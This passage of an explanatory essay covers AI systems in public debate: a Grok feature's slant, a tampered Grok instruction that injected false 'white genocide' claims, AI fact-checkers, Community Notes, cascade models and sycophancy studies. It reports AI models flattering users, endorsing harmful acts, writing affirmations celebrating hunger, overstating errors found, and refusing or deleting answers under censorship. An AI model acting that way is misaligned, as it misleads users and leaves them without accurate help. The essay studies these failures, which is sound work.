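To test "Explain this post", Tsirtsis and colleagues chose 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They sent each post to Grok 4.1 Fast five times with the feature's published instructions, and got three short claims of context each time. They then used GPT-5.4 to classify which side, if either, each of the 1,170 claims supported.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most supported the post's stance and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% credible interval of 9 to 38 points.

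They then removed the feature's four guidelines one at a time. One was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional). When they removed this one, the gap shrank by about 20 points and was no longer statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have foreseen this effect.

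The test covered one subject and used posts from 2016, but it shows that a platform can change the slant with a single sentence. It also shows that assistants don't always lean the same way, because the models that edited posts had generally pushed them in favour of abortion.

### The day Grok changed the subject

Finding that slant took an audit, but an earlier change to Grok's instructions was easy to notice. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions for Grok's replies on X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes those claims as false. One of the questions came from a baseball podcast asking about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*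 (2025).

Users noticed the same day, because the replies were public and unrelated to what they had asked. The episode lasted a few hours. The following night, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company had reversed the change, which had bypassed its usual review, and promised extra checks on employees who edit the instructions. xAI did not say what had happened to those responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

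xAI also promised to publish Grok's instructions, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. This did not prevent another failure in July, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and xAI had to remove an instruction. But publication is what allowed Tsirtsis and colleagues to test the guidelines for "Explain this post" one by one.

One edit changed Grok's replies across X, whereas no pharmacist can change overnight what every other pharmacist tells the wards. Central control also made the mistake quick to fix, while a false rumour among acquaintances has no single source to correct. The change was clumsy and easy to detect because it affected replies to questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer, including in replies to people who use Grok to check whether a post is true.

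### What EU law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that slanted edits and explanations are probably legal in the European Union. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing, but it isn't clear that they must test for slanted editing. The Act has stricter rules for systems meant to influence votes, but a tool for polishing posts isn't meant to do that. Platforms will also seldom have to label AI-edited text.

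The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections. But judges might not count a slanted edit as such a risk, because it may be neither false nor illegal. Nobody has yet shown that AI features that rewrite or annotate posts change votes or public opinion. The Act gives approved researchers access to platforms' data, which could help settle the question, though Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that the EU can enforce its rules against large technology companies.

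They also call for a large study on a real platform. LinkedIn had already randomised its suggestions for new contacts and could have done the same with its button for improving posts before removing it.

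## AI fact-checkers: mistakes caught and mistakes shared

AI systems that read people's writing can also find mistakes in it. The strongest example so far is in mathematics, where an AI system found a mistake that had stood in a published proof since 1986.

### Forty years in print

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and about 100 mathematicians spent decades proving that their list of them was complete. The proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version that a computer can check. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

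The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the unbalanced group theorem, which the whole classification depends on. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion that the 1986 proof needed. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it another way.

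Mathematics suits this kind of work because a machine can check the result. In Lean, a program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If an AI agent makes up a step, the test fails, so people don't have to trust the agent or spend much time on its mistakes.

People still have to check that the computer proved the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a few lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out positive whole-number solutions to equations such as *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³. The code's version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but doesn't check whether it matches the famous theorem. Checking the statement of Axiom's theorem is a big job because the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines.

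*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that a valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof it came from was right. An AI agent may replace a faulty step with one that works, and unless somebody records the change, readers of the original won't learn about the fault. Axiom plans to publish its list of errors in the old proof, which would make its new proof a correction of the old one.

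Without a kernel, false alarms can outnumber real errors. In November 2026 a widely shared post on X announced that Claude had found 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked an astrophysicist to look at a few that concerned papers he knew. One supposed error was a slightly generous description of a result the evidence supported, and Claude's correction relied too heavily on a calibration that specialists generally avoid. Durrett concludes that many of the errors were Claude's own and that people had spent their time correcting it. The sample was too small to estimate how many of the 872 were real.

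### Arguing with a believer

Most everyday claims have to be judged on evidence rather than proved like theorems, but AI can help with some of them. In a trial published in *Science* in 2024, researchers asked more than 2,100 people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then argued against the theory. The trial's manuscript, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), explains that the AI received each person's reasons at the start so that it could address them specifically. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

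Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that talking with a chatbot lowered people's belief in their chosen conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that most of that drop remained two months later. When people named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MKUltra experiments, the AI confirmed it and supplied more evidence, according to Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind*.

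A later experiment with nearly 1,000 people found that talking with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a person (ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*). A well-informed friend might do as well, but few people have a friend who knows that much about a topic like the moon landings. In three experiments with 2,724 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that AI could also talk people into believing conspiracy theories (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*).

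Telling people whether a headline is true seems to help them less than giving them an argument. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people an AI's fact-checks of news headlines. The AI identified 90% of the false headlines, but people did not get significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. That model is now old, and newer ones may give better explanations.

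In all these studies, researchers arranged the correction, but believers seldom look for someone to prove them wrong.

### "@grok is this true?"

Readers on X often ask Grok to fact-check a post by tagging it in a reply, and it usually answers in public within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the assistants' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok.

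It is hard to tell how often Grok is right, because experts disagree about the same posts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites newer figures from Renault's team for 188 posts, showing that Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Some of Grok's errors have been clear, however. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) discusses its wrong answers about war footage, at a time when an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport reached 6.8 million views.

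Wack and Warren collected requests for Grok to check posts from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. If those verdicts were right, about half of the users had doubted an accurate post, a mistake that is also worth correcting and that other systems neglect. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most left the reader with little to check.

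*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that Grok's public replies typically reached small audiences, which limits how many people they could correct. It also found that 76.8% of users had called on Grok only once.

Grok relies partly on the human fact-checkers it might replace. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes accurate Grok replies about the 2026 war in the Middle East that cited professional fact-checkers. Meanwhile, people may be checking less themselves. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports on a working paper by Zhou and Hou about Community Notes, the system that lets X's users add corrections to posts. In the three months after Grok arrived, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the trend of the previous three months. The drop resembles Stack Overflow's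 decline, though three months is a short period for projecting a trend.

### Notes that both sides find helpful

Anyone who joins Community Notes can propose a short note under a misleading post, and other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X does not simply count the ratings, since a large faction could then push its own notes through. In simplified form, its software predicts each rating as

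rating = *m* + *g* + *n* + *v* × *s*

Here *m* is the average of all ratings, *g* is how generous this rater usually is, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *s* is the note's slant. What remains is *n*, the note's helpfulness to people in general, and X shows the note only if *n* is high enough. The software works out *v* from who has agreed with whom in the past, without asking raters about their politics, but in practice *v* closely follows the divide between left and right.

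Suppose that 90 left-leaning contributors (*v* = −1) and 10 right-leaning ones (*v* = 1) rate two notes, and that all are equally generous. Everyone on the left and nobody on the right finds the first note helpful, while 80% of each side finds the second one helpful. The first note would win a simple vote, by 90% to 80%. But a slant of −0.5 explains the whole difference between the two sides' ratings of the first note, which leaves *m* + *n* at 0.5. The second note has no slant, so it wins with an *m* + *n* of 0.8.

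Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems propose notes, but only people rate them. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these systems, which their own team at SpaceXAI runs. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that X showed but received only 22% of contributors' ratings, partly because it deletes notes that are doing badly. The number of notes shown per day has risen by 86% since AI writers joined.

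Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X. They compared 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Among raters in the political centre, AI notes scored about 10 percentage points higher, and the advantage shrank toward both extremes. But X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better than the human ones.

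This division of work is promising because AI writes notes and people who often disagree with each other decide which ones appear. But raters judge helpfulness, which isn't quite the same as truth, and X's AI note writer learns from their ratings. A correct note that one side strongly dislikes is unlikely to appear, whether a person or an AI wrote it. X also never displays notes confirming that a post is accurate, so Community Notes can't help people who doubted a true post.

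AI wrote every proposed note on 42% of the posts with a displayed note. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that contributors were satisfied with the AI's note. Contributors may also be losing the habit of writing, because X's AI system often proposes a note before they do. People still wrote all the notes on 30% of these posts, so they are far from redundant.

### How a crowd stops thinking for itself

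The change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 was easy to spot, but an ordinary mistake by an AI fact-checker looks just like a correct verdict. When everyone can see a mistaken verdict, people's agreement with it can also make it look better supported than it is, a risk that a wrong answer to one person doesn't carry.

Economists described a similar problem among people in the early 1990s. Suppose people judge a news story one after another, and each can see the earlier verdicts. Each person's own impression is right 70% of the time. If the first two people call the story true, a third who thinks it false has two impressions against her one, so she does better to agree. The fourth person can't infer her impression from her verdict, so he faces the same two-to-one majority, as does everyone after him. In this situation, called an information cascade, people follow earlier verdicts and ignore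 their own evidence, so others never learn what that evidence was.

Now suppose everyone also sees an AI label that is right 80% of the time. When the label and a person's impression conflict, either the label is right and the person wrong (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24) or the reverse (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). The label is therefore right in 0.24 / 0.38 = 63% of conflicts, and a sensible person follows it. The next person learns nothing from that verdict and does the same. The cascade starts with the first person, and a crowd of any size is right 80% of the time.

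If 25 people had judged the story separately, without the label, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Following the label raises each person's accuracy from 70% to 80%, but lowers the majority's from 98% to 80%. The 98% figure assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, so it is too high for people who read the same newspapers.

Anyone who looks at the record afterwards can be badly misled. If 25 people reached the same verdict independently, the odds that they are right would be more than a billion to one, but if all 25 followed the label, the odds are only four to one.

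### When a better label makes a worse crowd

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out when an AI label keeps human evidence out of the record in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*. They measure the evidence from a source that is right with probability *p* as log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A label that is right 80% of the time counts for 1.39 and a person who is right 70% of the time for 0.85, so the label carries about as much evidence as 1.6 people. Human evidence never enters the record if the label carries at least as much evidence as one person's impression, a boundary they call the Gateway. Below that boundary, early verdicts still show what people think.

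When a weaker label is right 60% of the time, the first person trusts her own impression. If she agrees with the label, her choice and the label together outweigh the next person's impression, and a cascade begins. If she disagrees, the next person still relies on his own impression. A cascade against the label starts if he disagrees with it too, but if he agrees with it, the third person faces the same choice as the first.

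Let *k* be the chance that the crowd keeps a correct label. Either the first person agrees with it, or she disagrees and the second person restores the starting position, so *k* = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × *k*, which gives *k* = 0.89. When the label is wrong, the crowd needs two correct dissenters in a row to correct it. The chance *c* that this happens is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3*c*), which gives *c* = 0.62. For a label above the Gateway, *k* = 1 and *c* = 0, so the crowd keeps every correct answer and corrects no wrong ones.

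Based on these results, the table compares two crowds that see the same label. People in one crowd trust the label enough to follow it at once, while people in the other treat it as weaker evidence than their own impressions.

| Label is right | Crowd that follows the label | Crowd that trusts it less |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 77% |
| 69% | 69% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 95% | 87% |

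The first crowd can never be more accurate than the label. The second can never exceed 89% accuracy, even with a perfect label, because two mistaken dissenters can always overturn it. If people weigh labels rationally, a more accurate label can make the crowd less accurate. Improving a label from 69% to 71% accuracy moves it across the Gateway, and the crowd's accuracy falls from 80% to 71%.

The table also shows why Lu and colleagues found too much trust in a weak AI more harmful than too little trust in a strong one. The crowd loses 22 points by following a label that is right 55% of the time, but almost nothing by distrusting one that is right 85% of the time. The gap narrows as AI improves. Above about 84.5% accuracy, the crowd does best to follow the label, and at 95% it loses 8 points by distrusting it.

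### What people did with the label

Lu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment to see how real people weigh an AI label. The experiment had 480 sequences of 11 people. Each person judged whether a news story was real, looked at the earlier verdicts and then gave a final verdict for the next person to see. A third of the sequences had no AI label, a third showed one before people formed an impression and a third showed one afterwards.

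The AI was right 75% of the time, and people's own impressions only about 51.5%. Rational people who knew this would have followed the AI every time. But when the AI's label came second, the average person gave it about half the weight of their own impression and the same weight as 3.5 earlier verdicts. When the label came first, it had the same weight as about 6 earlier verdicts. So asking people what they think before showing them the AI's label preserves some independence.

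People varied widely around this average. About 46% trusted themselves much more than the AI, while about 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, which is enough to start a cascade. The rest were hard to classify. When the AI was wrong, groups that saw its label settled on the truth well under half the time, compared with about 54% for groups that didn't see it.

These people kept their own judgment in the record, but it was only slightly better than guessing. At 51.5% accuracy, a majority of 25 independent people would be right about 56% of the time, and it would take some 500 people to match the AI's 75%. The drop from 98% to 80% in the earlier example depends on people knowing something about the question. Ben and the other pharmacists know about the bottles, so a label that overrode their judgment would do real damage. For random headlines, following the AI would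 often have been wise. This was also a single experiment with 40 news stories, and many participants took part in several sequences.

### Different labels or an expert

Lu and colleagues simulated two remedies. The first gives each person a separate AI prediction instead of the same one. In a crowd of 60, where 40% trusted the AI too much and the rest too little, this raised accuracy from 85% to 99% with a strong AI and from 77% to 88% with a weak one. With the strong AI, the share of wrong labels that the crowd corrected rose from 19% to 99%.

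Those figures hold only if the AI predictions have independent errors. Leading assistants tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. They do still disagree, though. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave matching ratings for only 52.6% of the posts both checked, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. A reader who sees conflicting ratings at least learns that the matter isn't settled.

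The second remedy brings in an expert when a crowd takes unusually long to agree. People resist a wrong label more than a right one, so slow agreement suggests that the label is wrong. This uses the expert's time well as long as most people still trust their own impressions. In those simulations, the crowd kept nearly every right label and corrected about 70% of the wrong ones.

Calling in an expert when people disagreed worked much less well in the mixed crowd. With the strong AI, people who trusted it too much often started a cascade at once, and the crowd called the expert in only 13% of cases. This approach corrected 31% of the wrong labels, compared with 99% when people made their predictions separately. An expert who waits for signs of disagreement can't help when people who doubt the label don't say so.

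## Agreeable assistants and dissent that nobody else hears

A doubt doesn't help correct a mistake until someone voices it to a person who needs to hear it. If an assistant agrees with a user who is wrong, the user may never hear an objection. Users may also voice their own objections only to the assistant, so nobody else hears them.

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters its user when it shouldn't. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within a week of its release because it made the chatbot too sycophantic.

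### The GPT-4o update

After a model's basic training, OpenAI has it answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make answers similar to the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had seemed good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

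None of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the other results and began the release on Thursday 24 April.

Users soon began posting their conversations. One Reddit user shared a conversation in which ChatGPT praised a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick and advised investing $30,000 in it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

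By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to relying too much on short-term feedback and thanked the people who had spoken up. Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

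### Why users had to compare notes

Suppose an assistant praises 95% of good business plans and 90% of bad ones. Its praise is then almost no evidence that a plan is good, but a user who has shown it only one plan can't know that. The problem becomes obvious when ten people post their plans and the assistant's responses side by side, especially if some of the plans are deliberately terrible.

The thumbs-up button also collected the views of a great many users, and it helped cause the problem. Each person rated a private conversation by how much they liked it, and people tend to like praise, so the pooled ratings showed OpenAI what pleased people. The public posts let users see what the assistant had told others, which they needed to know to judge it. Users can therefore correct an assistant together, but they need to be able to see the answers it gives to others.

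Grok's replies about South Africa were public from the start, while ChatGPT's became public only when users chose to post them. OpenAI says it was also watching early usage and other internal signals that weekend, so the public posts were not its only evidence of a problem. The ChatGPT update was easy to spot because the model's tone changed within days. Users would have no such change to notice if an assistant had always been a little too agreeable.

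### How often models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured this everyday agreeableness in 11 models, including GPT-4o. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 descriptions of harmful acts (such as forging a supervisor's signature), and 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where Reddit's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

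The models took the author's side in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) quotes the reply, which called this "unconventional" but said it came from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

The study's best-known figure is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the chart behind it shows differences from the human rate. On the advice requests, people endorsed 39% of the actions, so the models endorsed about 87%. But these rates leave out replies that took no clear side, and a typical model took a clear side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies to the advice requests.

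The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a conflict and read an AI reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much the approving AI changed these ratings compared with the disapproving one.

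| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person. In these messages, 75% of those who had used the disapproving AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the approving one.

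Neither a warm tone nor an AI label significantly changed these effects. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. They rated the approving and disapproving AIs as equally objective, and were more inclined to return to the approving one. Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The other person in a quarrel is often the one with the most criticism of what the user did, and a user who sees no need to make amends may never hear that criticism.

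The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or none at all, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving AI making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. According to a 2025 preprint of the same study, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

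### Telling both sides they are right

If both people in a quarrel consult the same assistant, it may tell each of them that the other is to blame. Klem and Peters (2026) tested for this in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They paired each of 1,000 Reddit conflicts with a version told from the other side, then asked four models for a bare verdict on each version. DeepSeek's model cleared both parties in 43% of the pairs when used through the consumer app and in 82.3% through the API, the connection that programmers use.

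ChatGPT did the opposite, clearing both parties 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. Klem and Peters also measured how often the models validated the user's feelings, softened criticism or accepted the user's account. The rates on all four measures were as follows.

| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
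| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Nearly all research on sycophancy tests assistants through APIs, so it may understate the sycophancy most people encounter. But three of the four measures count behaviour that is often just good manners. The best evidence of a fault is an assistant telling each party to a dispute that they did nothing wrong and the other did, because it can't be right both times.

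### Some kinds of flattery have faded

Newer models have improved in some ways. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, the version Klem and Peters tested, though it is slightly more often discouraging or moralising. Recent models also rarely give in on plain facts. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports how four of them did on older tests, including whether a model accepts a false premise or retracts an answer when the user objects. Failure rates were at or near zero, with a high of 6.7%. In a test with only ten Reddit posts, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's slanted account of events half the time.

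Evidence is mixed on whether language models are becoming more sycophantic. *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* (Gubailovsky, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that Stanford researchers retested 50 known quirks of language models on 20 models released since mid-2024. Nearly half the quirks had practically vanished, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024 among 102 models. All 102 gave more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it.

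These studies use different tests, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A model that won't agree that Nice is the capital of France may still tell Ana she was right to snap at a colleague. She can't look up whether she was right, and she is likely to rate the answer highly.

### A biased adviser can be better than none

Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment that, unlike Cheng and colleagues' work, included a comparison group that got no AI advice. Each of 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, forecast share prices and how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided either alone or after chatting with an assistant, which was either ordinary or instructed to be more sycophantic.

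With the ordinary assistant, the gap between participants who started on opposite sides shrank by about a fifth, even though about 62% of its arguments supported the way the participant was leaning. If people had taken those arguments at face value, the gap should have widened, as 82% of the 249 experts in a separate survey expected. People also became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic assistant, 77% of the arguments were supportive, and the gap stayed about as wide as it was among people who decided alone.

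Even the ordinary assistant's biased advice included many arguments against the user's inclination, and someone deciding alone may not think of any. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users also expect some flattery and take it into account. Their participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, so companies may have little reason to make their assistants more flattering.

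The result is good news for people who would otherwise have consulted nobody. It is less reassuring about quarrels, because none of the 30 decisions involved admitting to treating someone badly. Neither study compared the assistant with a frank friend or colleague, which is what matters when people ask an assistant instead of a person.

### When everyone hides the same opinion

Dissent can also fail when many people disagree but don't tell each other. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when social pressure leads people to publicly express a preference they don't privately hold. In his account, people weigh the discomfort of pretending against the penalty for speaking out. The penalty shrinks as more people speak out, so each person would join in once visible opposition reached a certain level.

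When people hide their doubts, nobody knows how many others share them. An unpopular government can therefore look secure until shortly before it falls. In a 1991 article on the revolutions in eastern Europe, Kuran cites a survey that asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. A mistake in an office can go uncorrected for the same reason, if ten people doubt the boss's figures and each takes the others' silence for agreement.

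### One person in a hundred

Granovetter worked out the arithmetic of such situations in a 1978 paper, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

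If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the riot ends after one person breaks a window, because everybody else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second.

Granovetter also tried more realistic crowds, with thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As he increased the spread, the number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. So small differences can matter a great deal here too, but only near such a tipping point.

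### Complaints confided to an assistant

The same arithmetic applies to people who might speak up about a mistake. Suppose 100 hospital workers privately think a new rota is unsafe. One will say so unprompted, another will once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to 99. Each has a one-in-ten chance of complaining to an assistant instead of to colleagues. The chain stops at the first person who does that, because the next is waiting for one more colleague to speak. On average only nine people speak up (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ and so on), although all 100 would have done so without the assistant.

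This crowd is unusually fragile because it has only one person at each threshold. If the thresholds instead follow a bell curve centered on 25 with a standard deviation of 15, about 90 people still speak despite the same habit. With a standard deviation of 12.5, only about five do. Without the assistant, practically everyone would have spoken in both cases.

These numbers are inferred from the model, which the experiments on sycophancy didn't test. The model assumes that people who confide in an assistant would otherwise have told colleagues, but many might have told only a spouse or written in a diary. The Reddit advice communities that held steady after ChatGPT's release also suggest that people still share some problems with strangers.

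Where confiding in an assistant does replace talk among colleagues, they lose a low-risk way of finding out who agrees. If Ana grumbles about the rota over lunch, she hasn't committed herself to anything, but Ben learns that he isn't the only one worried. If she confides in an assistant instead, it can tell her that her concerns are reasonable, but she and Ben don't learn what the other thinks.

A sycophantic assistant could make Ana either less or more likely to speak up. A sympathetic reply might relieve her frustration enough that she lets the matter drop. But people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became more sure of themselves when an AI agreed with them, and a nurse who is sure that the rota is dangerous may be more willing to say so.

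In Kuran's account, the extent of hidden opposition can surprise even the government. But a company that runs an assistant and stores thousands of complaints about the same hospital or ministry could count them, while the people complaining still think they are alone. Whether it counts them, and whom it tells, would depend on its policies and on what the law lets the authorities demand.

### People on the edge of a protest

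The people most likely to settle for a private complaint are probably those who care only moderately. Research on protests suggests that they matter more than their commitment implies. In *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests* (2015), Pablo Barberá and colleagues examined Twitter messages about several protests, including those over Gezi Park in Istanbul in 2013. They separated a small, densely connected core of users from the many people around it who posted little. There were so many of these peripheral users that together they spread the protest's messages about as much as the core did. The researchers found no such pattern in conversations about the Oscars or the minimum wage.

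Passing on a message is much easier than joining a protest. Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld came closer to measuring protest itself in a 2017 study of 16 countries during the Arab Spring. He compared nearly 14 million tweets with records of protests, and found more protests after days when ordinary users with few followers had converged on the same hashtags. The activity of the best-connected users did not predict protests. A rumour of trouble could have caused both the tweets and the protests, so the study doesn't prove that the ordinary users' tweets led people to protest.

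Both studies used public posts, so they don't show that anyone has switched from posting about politics to confiding in a chatbot. They do suggest what a movement could lose if many of its less committed supporters made that switch. Committed activists would probably carry on, but they might look more isolated than they are.

### Chatbots that withhold

Governments that fear protest have long tried to keep people with complaints from uniting. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published a study of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites, collected before the censors could remove them. The censors often left harsh criticism of the government alone. They were much more likely to delete posts that might bring people together to act, even when those posts supported the government. In terms of the threshold model, the censors allowed complaints but tried to stop people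 from seeing who else was ready to act.

Chatbots give a government another means of control. Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". When DeepSeek's app became popular around the world in January 2025, users found that it would not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. It sometimes began answering a sensitive question and then deleted the answer.

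Pan and Xu Xu later put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also held back more than the others when asked in English, so censored Chinese-language training text can't be the whole explanation.

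When an assistant refuses to answer, users at least know that something is missing, and they can look elsewhere if they have other sources. They get no such warning when it gives a short answer that leaves out a protest. A search engine or a newspaper can leave things out too, but an assistant can also respond to a question that the user has in mind but doesn't ask. Someone who asks whether other towns have had trouble with a factory's waste is trying to find out whether they are alone, and an assistant under orders could say that it knows of no complaints.

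This is evidence of what an intermediary can withhold when a state requires it, but it doesn't show that assistants elsewhere hide dissent. Outside China, a more common problem is probably that an assistant never learned of other people's complaints, or that a summary dropped the minority view.

### Practising an objection

Private conversation can also prepare people to speak up. A junior nurse who thinks a consultant has made a mistake may stay silent because she doesn't know how to say it or isn't sure she is right. She can ask an assistant to check her reasoning and to play the consultant, so that she can make her first clumsy attempt without consequences.

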